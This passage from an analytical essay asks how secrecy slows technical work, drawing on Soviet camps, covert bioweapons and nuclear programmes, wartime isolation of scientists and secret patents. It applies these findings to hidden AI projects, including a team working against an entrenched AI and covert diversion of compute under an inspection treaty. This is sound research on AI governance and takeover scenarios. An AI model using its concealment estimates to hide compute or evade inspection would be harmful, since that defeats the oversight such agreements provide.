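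The officials had good personal reasons to delay. A camp commander who quietly broke the rules to get fuel was solely to blame, but if he first reported the problem to his superiors, they shared the blame for whatever happened. The superiors protected themselves in turn by consulting other departments. Signing a decision would have made a particular person responsible, so everyone avoided it. Even small matters were delayed. One camp asked for new official seals in November 1949 because its old ones had worn out, and it was still waiting the following April.

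However, the camps kept operating. Staff ignored or worked around the rules, and the fear gradually faded. Harrison's evidence, which comes mainly from one file, is not enough to calculate how much output the camps lost. He also concedes that waiting had one advantage, because the final rules may have made official what junior managers had already found to work.

The file also suggests that the high-priority atomic programme had a practical solution for rail shipments while ordinary camps were still writing letters about the problem. In July 1949 a transport official reported that mailbox numbers could work for these shipments, because the camps that built secret industrial sites for Glavpromstroi already used such numbers.

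### Was there a right amount of secrecy?

In Harrison's model, some secrecy benefits the ruler. Officials divert some output into unauthorised deals, and these losses, *s*, fall as secrecy, σ, increases. The costs of authorised business, *t*, rise with secrecy at an increasing rate. If potential output is *x*, the ruler keeps *x* − *s*(σ) − *t*(σ). He keeps the most when a little more secrecy would save as much diverted output as it would add in costs, or −*s*′(σ) = *t*′(σ).

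The Gulag file supports the part of this model in which costs rise with secrecy, but Harrison acknowledges that he has no evidence for the part in which losses fall. He also can't rule out that Stalin mistakenly imposed more secrecy than was best.

Harrison argues in *Secret Leviathan* that a little secrecy strengthens a state by keeping out opportunists and troublemakers. In an admiring review, the economist Anders Åslund (2023) raises one significant objection, which is that the Nordic countries have been extremely open since the eighteenth century and have the most capable states in the world. The Nordic countries do keep some military secrets, so they are evidence that a state needs very little secrecy, not that it needs none. But Åslund is right that Harrison has not demonstrated that a little secrecy strengthens a state.

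Fomin (2024), in *The myth of Leviathan*, disputes Harrison's view that Soviet leaders used secrecy mainly to stay in power. Fomin argues that the military threat was the main reason, and that other countries were also secretive in the Second World War and the Cold War. In Fomin's view, the Soviet Union differed because it stayed mobilised for war for so long. If so, the secrecy tax was just as large, but the state got something different for it. Hiding a weapons plant from a foreign air force has an obvious military use, though it is hard to see one in hiding a camp's address from its oil supplier.

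### From a police office to a laboratory

A secret police office is a poor model for estimating how much effort filing rules would take in a laboratory. Its officers mostly produced and handled paper, so the rules for paper took up much of their time. The same rules would take a smaller share of effort from a physicist, who also needs instruments, materials and time to think, or from an AI developer, who needs compute. A dozen people in hiding would hardly keep ledgers, since a ledger is dangerous if the wrong party finds it.

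On the other hand, a count of files leaves out missed discoveries, which Szilard thought were the greatest harm secrecy did to research. The KGB could lose a good deal of communication between departments and still watch its suspects, but the Columbia physicists could not lose that much and still do their bomb research. So the 34 per cent figure is neither an upper nor a lower limit for a laboratory.

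Vetting could do more harm in research than in routine work, because a laboratory may depend on a few exceptional people. The KGB had little direct evidence of anyone's loyalty. In 1972 its office in the Lithuanian city of Panevėžys listed 128 items of compromising evidence against 79 people in senior positions, and only three concerned current suspicious behaviour. Most of the rest concerned family background or events at least twenty years old. Harrison thinks such checks must have held back loyal people and let through disloyal ones with clean records. But managers often kept people they needed. The scientific director of Arzamas-16, Yuly Khariton, was an exception to the usual standards, because he had studied at Cambridge and the Soviet government had expelled his father from the country.

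The Soviet defence industry resembles a laboratory more closely than the KGB does. Harrison finds that weapons designers in the 1930s used secrecy to fend off both competitors and potential buyers. Factory managers withheld their production costs from the defence ministry, although the law tied their prices to those costs. Groves had also kept bad news from his superiors, but within three years a test would show whether his bombs worked. A secret project without such a test could keep reporting success for much longer.

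Over time, the leaders no longer knew the facts as well. The Soviet Union began hiding its military spending again around 1960, during arms-control talks, and kept doing so for decades. In the 1980s, Mikhail Gorbachev's government needed to know the current total to decide how much to spend on defence. Gorbachev believed that two or three people in the country knew the figure, but Harrison concludes that nobody did.

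## How well did covert weapons programmes work?

Covert weapons programmes are the closest historical match to a hidden AI project because they faced someone who could stop them. The Soviet closed cities were also hidden from foreign governments, but those governments had no power to shut them down.

Most of the covert biological weapons programmes that historians know about achieved little for the years and money they took. The need to stay hidden was one reason, but fear and incompetent leadership also did a lot of damage, and the three usually occurred together. Some nuclear projects with small teams did much better, mainly when they were building something others had already shown to work.

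### Know-how that nobody can write down

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015) is the fullest account of how covertness affects technical work. Between 2008 and 2012 she interviewed former members of the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes. In an interview on the podcast *Hear This Idea*, she says that she and a colleague spoke to technicians, managers and administrative staff as well as scientists.

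Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the main obstacle to making a biological weapon is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by practice and personal contact and cannot fully write down. Officials have often assumed that anyone with the right materials, equipment and published papers could make one. *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development*, Nolan's (2016) review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, compares this knowledge to knowing how to ride a bicycle, which nobody can teach with a manual.

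People with tacit knowledge often don't notice that they have it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make such a weapon, and he replied that it would be easy. When she asked him to go through the work stage by stage, he kept thinking of other things they would need to know, and by the end he had changed his mind. Veterans of the American programme reacted the same way.

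Tacit knowledge also takes a long time to acquire. In the 1970s, a new Soviet facility recruited leading civilian virologists, who needed about five years to learn weapons work even with specialists from another facility training them. The Americans had no such teachers when they started, and their veterans said it took them about two decades.

In a large project, no one person knows everything the team knows. People learn from one another by working close together and moving between teams. They share more with colleagues they trust, and they can learn from failures only if it is safe to admit them.

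Secrecy works against each of these conditions. Leaders who fear a raid will spread a programme over several sites, and people who travel between the sites could reveal their locations. Fear of informers weakens trust, and leaders choose staff for loyalty over skill. Someone who wants to report a failure has nobody outside the programme to turn to if the leaders don't want to hear it.

Moving a secret programme even once can destroy know-how. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect that secretly tried to make biological weapons, moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of book reviews with the author's reply, reports that the sect lost tacit knowledge in the move and that the work failed as a result.

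### Five programmes compared

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compares five biological weapons programmes. The spending figures are estimates.

| Programme | Duration | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | $35 billion | Several working weapons, but none of the new generation it had pursued since the 1970s |
| United States | 27 years | $700 million | A small arsenal that did not meet the military's needs |
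| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassinations |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | About $10 million | No working weapon |

The Soviet Union started its biological weapons programme twenty years before the United States and spent about 50 times as much, yet Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says the two programmes had achieved similar results by the 1960s. The Soviet Union then signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and secretly expanded its programme. Over the next two decades, its work on a new generation of weapons never got beyond the exploratory stage.

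The table doesn't isolate the effect of covertness. The American programme was classified but not covert, and it disappointed too. About a dozen agencies had a say in its decisions, and no one person kept its funding steady. The smaller programmes were hidden, but they were also short of expertise. Aum Shinrikyo is the most like a hidden AI project in that it had to hide from its own country's police, but it staffed its programme with novices, and a hidden AI team could probably recruit better people.

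Changes within a single programme are more informative, because the country and the type of work stay the same. Nolan reports that the Soviet government occasionally let scientists communicate more openly to advance an innovation or increase production, and that success rates measurably improved. The American programme was overly classified in its early years and had problems similar to the later Soviet ones, but it later allowed regular contact with academics and other outsiders. These comparisons support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, though not conclusively, because Soviet leaders relaxed the rules for work they particularly wanted and may also have given it more money and attention.

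Scholars also disagree about what counts as success. In Eden and colleagues, the political scientist Jacques Hymans complains that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book never clearly defines it. She replies that a programme succeeds when it has a weapon that could cause mass casualties when delivered, and that only the Soviet Union and the United States achieved this. Hymans thinks it is unfair to call the South African programme a failure, because its main task was to equip assassins and it did. Few people can audit a covert programme, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that the South African director, Wouter Basson, was completely free of political and military control and used that freedom to enrich himself.

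### Forbidden to talk to the next team

A biological weapons programme passes its work through several teams, from laboratory research through larger-scale production to testing and weapon design. Something that works for one team often fails for the next, because living material reacts to small changes in its surroundings. The teams then have to consult each other repeatedly until they find out what changed. Written instructions help only up to a point. People don't always record the adjustments they make as they work, sometimes because they don't realise that the adjustments matter.

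The Soviet authorities decided not to create direct links between the units of their programme, so that each person would know little about the whole. A unit that received work from another could not ask its developers what they had done. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, this caused many failures when the work moved to a larger scale. The lack of links also meant that improvements made at one facility usually didn't benefit the others.

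Hymans suggests that the fragmentation may have helped. Scientists in a huge, divided programme could avoid complete control by Moscow, whereas Iraq's smaller staff could not escape Saddam Hussein's control. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects this because the KGB, the Communist Party and the official trade unions had representatives in every Soviet facility. Their presence proves that Moscow was watching, but it could still have controlled some facilities better than others. She herself credits some of the programme's achievements to facility directors who got around the system. Good directors could therefore limit the damage, but they could not share what they had learned with the rest of the programme.

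An AI project may also pass work between teams, with one preparing the training data, another training the model and a third testing it. If the testers don't know what data the model was trained on, they may not know which faults to look for. A small hidden team could avoid this problem by having the same people do all three jobs, though each of them could then reveal more if caught.

### Why frightened staff faked results

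Leaders of the Soviet, Iraqi and Aum Shinrikyo programmes punished failure severely, and some of their staff reported false results or invented data. This typically started when a leader set a goal without knowing what was feasible. Scientists who missed the goal could expect immediate punishment if they admitted it, but would be punished for claiming success only if someone found out.

Acting on the false report, the leader ordered the next step, which relied on a result that did not exist. Colleagues could not help solve a problem that nobody had admitted, and if their own work later failed, they might look for the cause in the wrong place. Nolan adds that some Soviet scientists followed instructions even when they knew the work would fail.

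These problems can also arise without secrecy. Nolan sees a parallel in American missile defence, where unrealistic political expectations are said to have led to exaggerated performance results. But that programme is public enough for outside scientists to dispute its claims. In a covert programme, anyone who could check a result usually works for the same leader as the people who produced it, and fears the same punishment.

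Members of a hidden AI team might hesitate to report a serious fault even if they were all volunteers with no dictator to fear, because fixing it would take time and increase everyone's risk of discovery. Without lying, they might still do harm by running fewer tests or accepting an encouraging result too readily.

### Iraq, Libya and the trouble with dictators

Iraq under Saddam Hussein and Libya under Muammar Gaddafi both tried and failed to build nuclear weapons. Both programmes were well funded and had international assistance, according to *Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer*, Asmussen's review of that political scientist's book about them. A lack of money therefore does not explain the failures.

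Braut-Hegghammer spent years in archives and interviewed scientists and decision-makers from Iraq and Libya. The Wilson Center's *Unclear Physics* summarises her argument that state capacity was crucial to how each country's programme turned out. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, written for War on the Rocks, she explains that dictators like these weaken state institutions to keep power in their own hands. The state then cannot plan, carry out or review a complicated technical project, and the leader may believe that the work is going very well when nothing is working. Eden and colleagues describe her evidence that fearful scientists and officials in both countries gave unrealistic estimates of their progress and of how long the work would take.

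Libya never came close to building a nuclear weapon, but Iraq was dangerously near a breakthrough when the 1991 Gulf War ceasefire interrupted its work, according to CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*. Both programmes were secret and both countries had dictators, so neither secrecy nor dictatorship can explain why Iraq got so much further. Braut-Hegghammer more convincingly attributes the gap to differences in what each state was able to organise.

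Hymans also puts most of the blame on management. He argues that the regimes and groups that most want such weapons are the least likely to succeed, because they routinely violate the norms of professional science. Iraq's biological programme, for example, began with reasonably good scientists, but the regime soon replaced them with party loyalists.

South Africa offers another way to separate the effects of secrecy from those of management. While its biological programme was producing little except poisons, the same government secretly built six nuclear bombs, which it dismantled before revealing their existence in 1993. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted preparations for a nuclear test, and foreign pressure made the government abandon the test site, but the programme continued. The biological and nuclear programmes had different aims and resources, so the comparison is loose, but it shows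 that a covert programme can succeed at a difficult technical task if the organisation behind it is competent.

Secrecy probably made the mistakes in Iraq and Libya harder to correct, because it kept out people who could have told the leaders the truth. But these dictators punished people at home who told them the truth, so they might have ignored outsiders too. The two failures are therefore weaker evidence about well-run secret projects than they first appear.

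### Small teams that succeeded

R. Scott Kemp's research on the gas centrifuges that enrich uranium is the best evidence that a small team can do this kind of work. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries (MIT News, *3 Questions*). He found that 14 countries acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources" (quoted in Nextgov, *Expert*, 2014). Australia's programme, for example, began with two engineers and had no more than six researchers during its first three years. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp concludes that nearly all states could now make a basic centrifuge without foreign help.

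The centrifuge programmes seriously challenge the view that every advanced technology requires a large organisation and decades of practice. However, the centrifuge builders knew that the basic design worked, whereas the Soviet biologists were trying to create weapons that nobody had made before. Jenkins points out in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that the information needed to build centrifuges had long been public. Centrifuges also behave far more predictably than living organisms.

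Many of the centrifuge teams did not have to hide from anyone who might attack them. Kemp's list includes Italy and Sweden, which never built nuclear weapons. His evidence shows how few people the work required, but it is a weaker guide to how they would have performed in hiding. Kemp also agrees with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that running a research and development programme is still hard, and he says this seems to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq.

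The Soviet biological programme is a different sort of counter-example, because it was badly organised but still produced a great deal. Eden and colleagues cite a report that it made hundreds of tons of one agent, even after the Soviet Union had signed the treaty. Hymans asks how such a poorly structured programme accomplished anything. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that capable directors used the country's existing expertise, while the programme as a whole wasted enormous resources.

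If she is right, money can make up for much of the harm that covertness does to familiar work. The Soviet programme spent $35 billion and could produce older types of weapon in large quantities, but it failed to develop the new ones. A hidden AI project would not have that much money, so it would have to rely on being small and well run.

### The programmes nobody found

Historians can study these programmes largely because the people in charge of them lost. The Soviet Union collapsed, Iraq lost a war, apartheid ended, and the Japanese police arrested Aum Shinrikyo's leaders after the sect attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon in 1995. If the leaders of a competent programme stayed in power, its archives would still be closed and its veterans would not be free to talk. The known cases may therefore make covert work look less effective than it is.

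Some programmes have stayed hidden for a long time. According to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, Iran had worked secretly on centrifuges for more than 15 years when it confirmed in 2003 that it was building two plants. With a 3 per cent risk of exposure each month, the illustrative figure used earlier, a programme would have only about a 0.4 per cent chance (0.97^180) of staying hidden for 15 years. Iran was either very lucky or faced a much lower risk. An entrenched AI might watch far more closely than human intelligence agencies did, so we cannot infer from Iran's experience what risk a counter-AI project would face.

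The bias could also run in the other direction. Successful programmes tend to come to light, because a government that has built a nuclear weapon often wants its rivals to know. A small programme that achieves nothing can close without anyone learning it existed. Jenkins counts only nine countries known or suspected to have done clandestine nuclear work after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and says all but Iraq and Syria gave it up voluntarily or under persuasion, well short of a weapon. Kemp warns, though, that a clandestine centrifuge programme is enormously difficult to detect. We cannot calculate a reliable success rate from so few cases when we don't know how many others are missing.

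### Is AI research this kind of craft?

Much of AI research can be written down. A copied model will work much as it did for its makers if the new team has suitable hardware and software. A biological experiment, by contrast, may fail when the same scientist repeats it in another laboratory. A hidden team that downloaded an open-weight model would start with something that already worked, as the centrifuge builders did. Current models can also explain methods and write code, which could replace some of the help newcomers once needed from experienced colleagues.

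Training a new frontier model is harder to learn from documents. Developers have to choose the data, judge whether a result from a small experiment will hold at a much larger scale, and work out why a long training run on thousands of chips has started to fail. Companies keep many of these details secret, and published papers tend to describe what worked. Leading developers also pay a great deal for researchers who have done this work before. They may partly be paying for talent, or to keep those people away from competitors, but they probably would not pay so much if newcomers could learn everything from papers.

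AI research therefore probably depends less on tacit knowledge than biological weapons work did, but more than building a basic centrifuge does. Working covertly might hinder a team fairly little if it only had to adapt an existing model, but would hinder it much more if it had to go beyond what others had published. Making a highly capable model reliably aligned would require going beyond published work, because nobody has yet published a method that is known to work.

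## How much does isolation from other researchers slow science?

The covert weapons programmes were isolated, but many were also badly led or short of expertise, so we can't tell from their histories how much of the harm came from isolation. Economists have measured its effect more directly by finding events that suddenly cut some researchers off from knowledge while similar researchers kept their access. They then compare what the two groups produced afterwards.

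A closed project can lose what it would have learned from outsiders, and outsiders can lose the chance to build on work the project does not publish. Only the first loss slows the project itself.

The best evidence of how much researchers lose when they are cut off from others' work comes from the First World War, when American biochemists' output fell by about a third compared with that of American biologists, who had relied less on German research. Studies of secret patents mostly measure how secrecy harms outsiders, so they are weaker evidence of how much it would slow a secret project itself.

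### Scientists on opposite sides of a war

World War I divided scientists into an Allied camp, which included Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their Central colleagues until 1926.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used date stamps in Harvard's library to measure how late foreign journals arrived. One German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before World War I, about 500 days in 1917 and still 100 days in the early 1920s. The British journal *Nature* took 10 days before the war and 27 during it. Scientists also held far fewer large international congresses, with 443 between 1900 and 1914 but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

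After 1914, the share of scientists' citations that went to recent research from the opposing camp in the First World War fell by about 85 per cent relative to research from home. Citations to the opposing camp's pre-war research did not fall disproportionately, which suggests that scientists were unaware of the newer work, not simply refusing to cite an enemy.

Iaria and colleagues estimated the effect of lost access by comparing scientists who had relied on frontier research from abroad with those who had relied on it from home. Comparing output before and after 1914 would not have isolated this effect, because the war disrupted research in many other ways. They defined frontier research as the most cited papers in each field, and measured reliance by what scientists in each field and country had cited before the war. In American biochemistry, 32 per cent of citations to frontier research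 were to work from the Central camp, compared with 6 per cent in American biology. Both groups lived through the same war in the same country, but the biochemists lost access to much more of the research they had been using.

In simplified form, the model for a scientist's output *Y* in a given year is:

*Y* = β₁ × (enemy share × after 1914) + β₂ × (allied share × after 1914) + scientist + year + other controls

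The "scientist" term accounts for some people always publishing more than others, and the "year" term removes anything that affected everyone in a given year. β₁ is the extra change in output after 1914 for scientists who had relied on the enemy camp's frontier research rather than on research from home.

The estimates imply that American biochemists published about 33 per cent fewer papers a year after 1914, compared with American biologists. Italian physicists, who had relied unusually heavily on research from the other camp, published 55 per cent fewer than if they had used only frontier research from home. At those rates, the biochemists would need about 1.5 times as long to produce the same number of papers, and the physicists 2.2 times as long. These are large effects, although paper counts are only a rough guide to how long a particular project would take.

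The very best papers mattered most. Reliance on the top 1 per cent of research led to about twice the decline in output that the same degree of reliance on the top 3 per cent did (β₁ was −1.73 and −0.78 respectively, in standard deviations). In the strictest version of the model, which compares countries within the same camp and field, the decline was closer to one and a half times as large.

Important discoveries seem to have suffered even more than ordinary papers. In fields that relied on foreign research, a scientist's chance of publishing work that led to a Nobel Prize nomination had been about 1 in 1,000 each year, and it fell by an estimated amount that would leave it close to zero. But the sample included only 234 nominees, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

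Iaria and colleagues tried to rule out other effects of the war as explanations for their results. The results hold when they exclude chemists, many of whom worked on weapons, and when they account for each country's war deaths. They also collected more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died in disproportionate numbers.

However, scientists who had relied on research from allied countries also seem to have published less, although their journals were delayed much less. Their estimated decline was about half as large, as one would expect if access was the cause. But for the top 1 per cent of research, the difference between the two declines could easily be due to chance (p = .136). The scientists who had relied on the enemy camp also had not recovered by 1930, even though the journals were arriving almost as quickly as before the war. The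 isolation may have done lasting damage, or something else may have been holding these fields back.

The estimates are probably too low for a completely isolated project, because American biochemists eventually got the German journals and could talk to one another and to British colleagues throughout.

### Eleven thousand secret patents

In July 1940 the US Congress allowed the Patent Office to order inventors to keep their inventions secret. An order suspended the patent application, and anyone who disclosed the invention could later face up to two years in prison. By the end of the war the office had issued about 11,200 orders, on subjects including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It lifted nearly all of them on 30 November 1945.

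In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied what happened to the firms and their inventions. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which the government kept secret after 1945, so his results do not cover the atomic bomb.

Gross first compared firms by the share of their wartime patent applications that the government had made secret. All the firms had patented before the war and received at least one secrecy order. Firms with a high share of secret applications were less likely to patent in the affected fields after the war, and the effect lasted until at least 1960, when his data on firms end. His estimates imply that a firm with all its applications in a field under secrecy orders was 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946–50 than a firm with almost none. The difference was 67 points for firms with fewer than 20 patents before the war and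 22 points for larger firms, but the estimate for larger firms is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

These firms had lost the chance to profit from their own inventions, not access to other people's knowledge. Small firms without a government customer had few alternatives. A hidden project that never meant to sell anything would not have this problem.

Gross measured the harm to other inventors by comparing patents kept secret for different lengths of time, because officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, which made a comparison with ordinary patents unreliable. An invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one filed in 1945 would be secret for less than a year. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely than those from 1940 to be cited later, after allowing for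 the normal differences between patents of those years. Most of the gap was in citations from inventions filed three or four years later. This suggests that a generation of follow-on inventions was never made, but that inventors did not permanently forget the original ideas.

Gross found no such loss for government contractors, possibly because they could ask permission to share a secret invention with people who needed it, such as military suppliers. Free discussion among senior scientists helped Los Alamos in a similar way.

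The orders seem to have kept the inventions out of print. Gross identified technical words that first appeared in the titles of patents filed during the war and tracked them in other patents and in Google's collection of scanned books. Before 1945, words from secret patents did not become more common than words from other patents, but use of the words from secret patents jumped once the government lifted the orders. This test would not detect spying, though, since a foreign government that stole an invention would be unlikely to write about it publicly.

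Patent data also can't show whether the affected firms invented less or just stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks they invented less, because large firms would have reacted more strongly if firms had changed only how they protected their ideas. He doesn't know the effect on American invention as a whole. The fields with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly before and after the war, so the total harm may have been limited.

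### Secrecy and access in peacetime

The United States still issues secrecy orders, though much less often. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) studies orders on patents filed between 1982 and 2000. The orders lasted about four years on average. Because inventions can't be cited while they are secret, the study looks at the earlier patents they built on. It compares 1,313 of these with 3,176 other patents in the same technology and from the same year that had received the same number of citations up to the date of the order.

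During the secrecy period, the rate of inventions building on the earlier patents was 40 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. It stayed lower after the government lifted the orders. The decline was similar among firms outside the defence industry, so a change in how defence companies use patents cannot fully explain it. But officials did not choose which inventions to keep secret at random, and two lines of research with the same number of citations may still have had different prospects.

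Between 1975 and 1997, the US Patent Office opened regional patent libraries, which gave local inventors a practical way to read other people's patents before the internet. Local patenting rose after the libraries opened, according to a study by Jeffrey Furman and colleagues that De Rassenfosse and colleagues describe. This is evidence that inventors benefit from reading other people's patents, because the libraries did not change inventors' own legal rights. The increase would overstate the benefit if the office tended to open libraries where invention was about to grow anyway.

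A US law that took effect in late 2000 made most patent applications public after 18 months. CEPR's *Patent publication and innovation*, a column by economists who studied the change, reports that research spending, patenting and innovation rose, although 26 Nobel laureates had opposed earlier disclosure, arguing that it would discourage invention. The economists compared research spending where the law made the most difference with spending where it made the least. This comparison is less reliable because the dot-com collapse happened at about the same time and hit some industries much harder than others.

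### An idea discovered twice

A closed organisation can still be the first to have an important idea, as happened with public-key cryptography. Earlier encryption methods required two people to share a secret key before they could exchange secret messages. With public-key cryptography, the recipient can publish one key that anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keep a second key private to decrypt it.

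According to The Aperiodical, James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, wrote two papers in 1970 on the possibility of encryption without a shared secret key, and GCHQ later released them. His scheme was impractical, but his colleague Clifford Cocks found a workable method in 1973 and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974, according to Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*. The Americans Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976 without knowing of the GCHQ work. A year later, three researchers at MIT announced essentially the same method as Cocks's, now called RSA.

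GCHQ disclosed its work only in 1997. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

GCHQ appears to have made little use of its lead. Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* says the agency was reportedly hesitant to use the method because it didn't know whether the method was foolproof. This account is second-hand, but the doubt would have been reasonable, because cryptographers gain confidence in a method when many capable people try to break it and fail, and GCHQ could ask only people with security clearance. Once RSA was public, researchers around the world could attack it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* says the public discovery became the foundation for the most commonly used security protocols on the internet.

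GCHQ's mathematicians could read whatever academics published, even though their own work was secret, so the case does not show that isolation is harmless to discovery. Outsiders also lacked GCHQ's ideas for a fairly short time, rediscovering the general idea within six years and Cocks's method within four.

### Reading without publishing

A project that lets information in but not out, like GCHQ, can avoid much of the loss that scientists suffered after 1914. Its staff can read new papers on the day they appear, as long as doing so does not expose the project. But they could not ask an author what a paper left out or hear at a conference which results the experts doubt. Iaria and colleagues argue that personal contact helps scientists recognise which of the millions of papers published each year are at the frontier. The war cut scientists off from journals and meetings at about the same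 time, so the study cannot show how much each contributed to the fall in output.

Keeping a method secret can also hurt the project later, because outsiders can't improve the method or find its flaws, and the project can't learn from their work. This matters little to a project that will finish in a year or two, unless it has missed a flaw that outsiders would have caught.

A project that reads other people's research but publishes none of its own depends on others continuing to publish. Gross points out that when secrecy restricts information, a firm sees less of its rivals' work, but its rivals also see less of the firm's. A single closed project among many open ones can still learn from the others while hiding its own work. If they all close, they all lose access to each other's work. Competitors also have the most reason to hide their best results, as the leading AI companies already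 do, and the 1914 study suggests that these are the results a project most needs to see.

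## How fast could a hidden AI project work?

A hidden AI project would probably take several times as long as an open one with the same goal, mainly because it needs a great many chips, which are hard to hide. Secrecy rules and isolation would also slow it down, but less than a severe shortage of compute would.

The builders would still have advantages that covert weapons programmes lacked. They could download much of what they need, and AI systems could do some of their research. But most of these advantages depend on chips or on contact with the outside world, so they would shrink if an entrenched AI controlled both.

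### How AI differs from a bomb

An AI team can download a working open-weight model, and these models generally trail the best closed ones by months. Atomic bombs couldn't be copied this way. Even with the American design, Soviet scientists needed years to produce the plutonium for one.

That lag understates how far behind the team would be, because it compares open models only with closed models the public can see. Companies also have newer models that they hold back. Anthropic, for example, held back Model 2 for at least three months. If open models trailed released closed models by, say, six months, a team starting from open weights would be about nine months behind the best internal systems.

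Once a model can write good training code, every copy of it can too, whereas the Soviet virologists needed about five years to learn weapons work from specialists. Using copies instead of staff also avoids resignations and leaks to friends. And a team can test an AI indoors, out of view of satellites like the one that spotted South Africa's preparations for a nuclear test.

Having a model is different from knowing how to build a better one. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, a statement to a US commission on relations with China, Lohn (2026) treats model weights, algorithms, chips and tacit knowledge about training as separate things that China may want to steal. A hidden team with only the weights would still need to get the other three.

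AI systems can supply some of the missing expertise, because they now do part of AI research. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores have been rising faster since October 2025. This is consistent with AI greatly accelerating research, though other changes, such as more compute, could explain some of the speedup. IFP, an American think tank, thinks that even deliberately slowed automated AI research might improve AI much faster than today's research does.

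Automation also reduces the number of people who could reveal a project. In his AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo expects AGI to let research proceed with fewer humans than earlier secret projects such as Dragonfly and Maven needed. Dragonfly was Google's planned censored search engine for China, and Maven was its image analysis work for the US military. Both became public in 2018 after employees objected to them.

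### Compute

Frontier AI needs so much hardware that its data centres are easy to notice. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects a future supercomputer needing 9 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors. According to the same paper, the compute used to train the most notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010. If that growth continues, a hidden project that started with a tenth of the compute of the largest training run, and could not buy more, would have less than 1 per cent of the compute of the largest run two years later.

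The most detailed public work on how much compute someone could hide accompanies *AI 2040*, a policy scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Under Plan A, the course it recommends, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centres. In their summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that their owners could declare.

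The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates how much AI compute China could secretly divert if it began a year before the deal. The result, quoted by a reader in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, is that China could take between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's total (an 80 per cent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The median was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on the computing power of Nvidia's H100 chip. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 1.5 million of them would need about a gigawatt before cooling. Newer chips do the same work with less power, and a government could spread them over many sites, but this would still be a large load to hide.

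A national project that did not have to hide could get far more computing power. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that the United States could gather about 27 million H100-equivalents, 18 times the median estimate for the hidden Chinese project. The two estimates are based on different dates and budgets, so the ratio is only approximate.

A hidden project has no customers to serve, which frees some compute. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of AI competition, Gan (2026) assumes that a company working at full speed puts half its compute into making models more capable, 5 per cent into safety research and the other 45 per cent into serving customers. Gan also assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. Under these assumptions, a hidden project that moved the customers' share into capability research would work about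 38 per cent faster (√(0.95/0.5) ≈ 1.38). However, it would have no revenue to buy more chips.

### People, ideas and feedback

A hidden project cannot advertise for staff. One participant in a discussion with the governance team of MIRI, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, points out that few people have the know-how for frontier development and that many would face social pressure not to join a banned project. Outsiders would also notice if well-known researchers disappeared. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb.

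Copies of a model could replace some of these people, but the copies run on the same chips that the project needs for training and experiments, so a shortage of chips also limits how many copies the project can run.

The team could still read published research, but leading companies now publish less than they used to. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that OpenAI described GPT-3's design, data and training in detail in 2020, and that in 2022 Google published detailed results on how a model's performance depends on its size, data and compute. A team relying on papers would know older methods much better than current ones.

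Secrecy may hinder a team's experiments more than its reading. Some ideas that work on small models fail on large ones, and a hidden team could run only a few large trials, so it would have to guess more often about which ideas work at scale.

How much this matters depends on where better algorithms come from. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader claims that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, a small team could neither discover most improvements nor benefit much from them. Another reader expects researchers to find an algorithm efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware. Neither gives evidence that settles the question. If the second reader is right, any estimate based on counting chips greatly underestimates how fast a hidden project could work.

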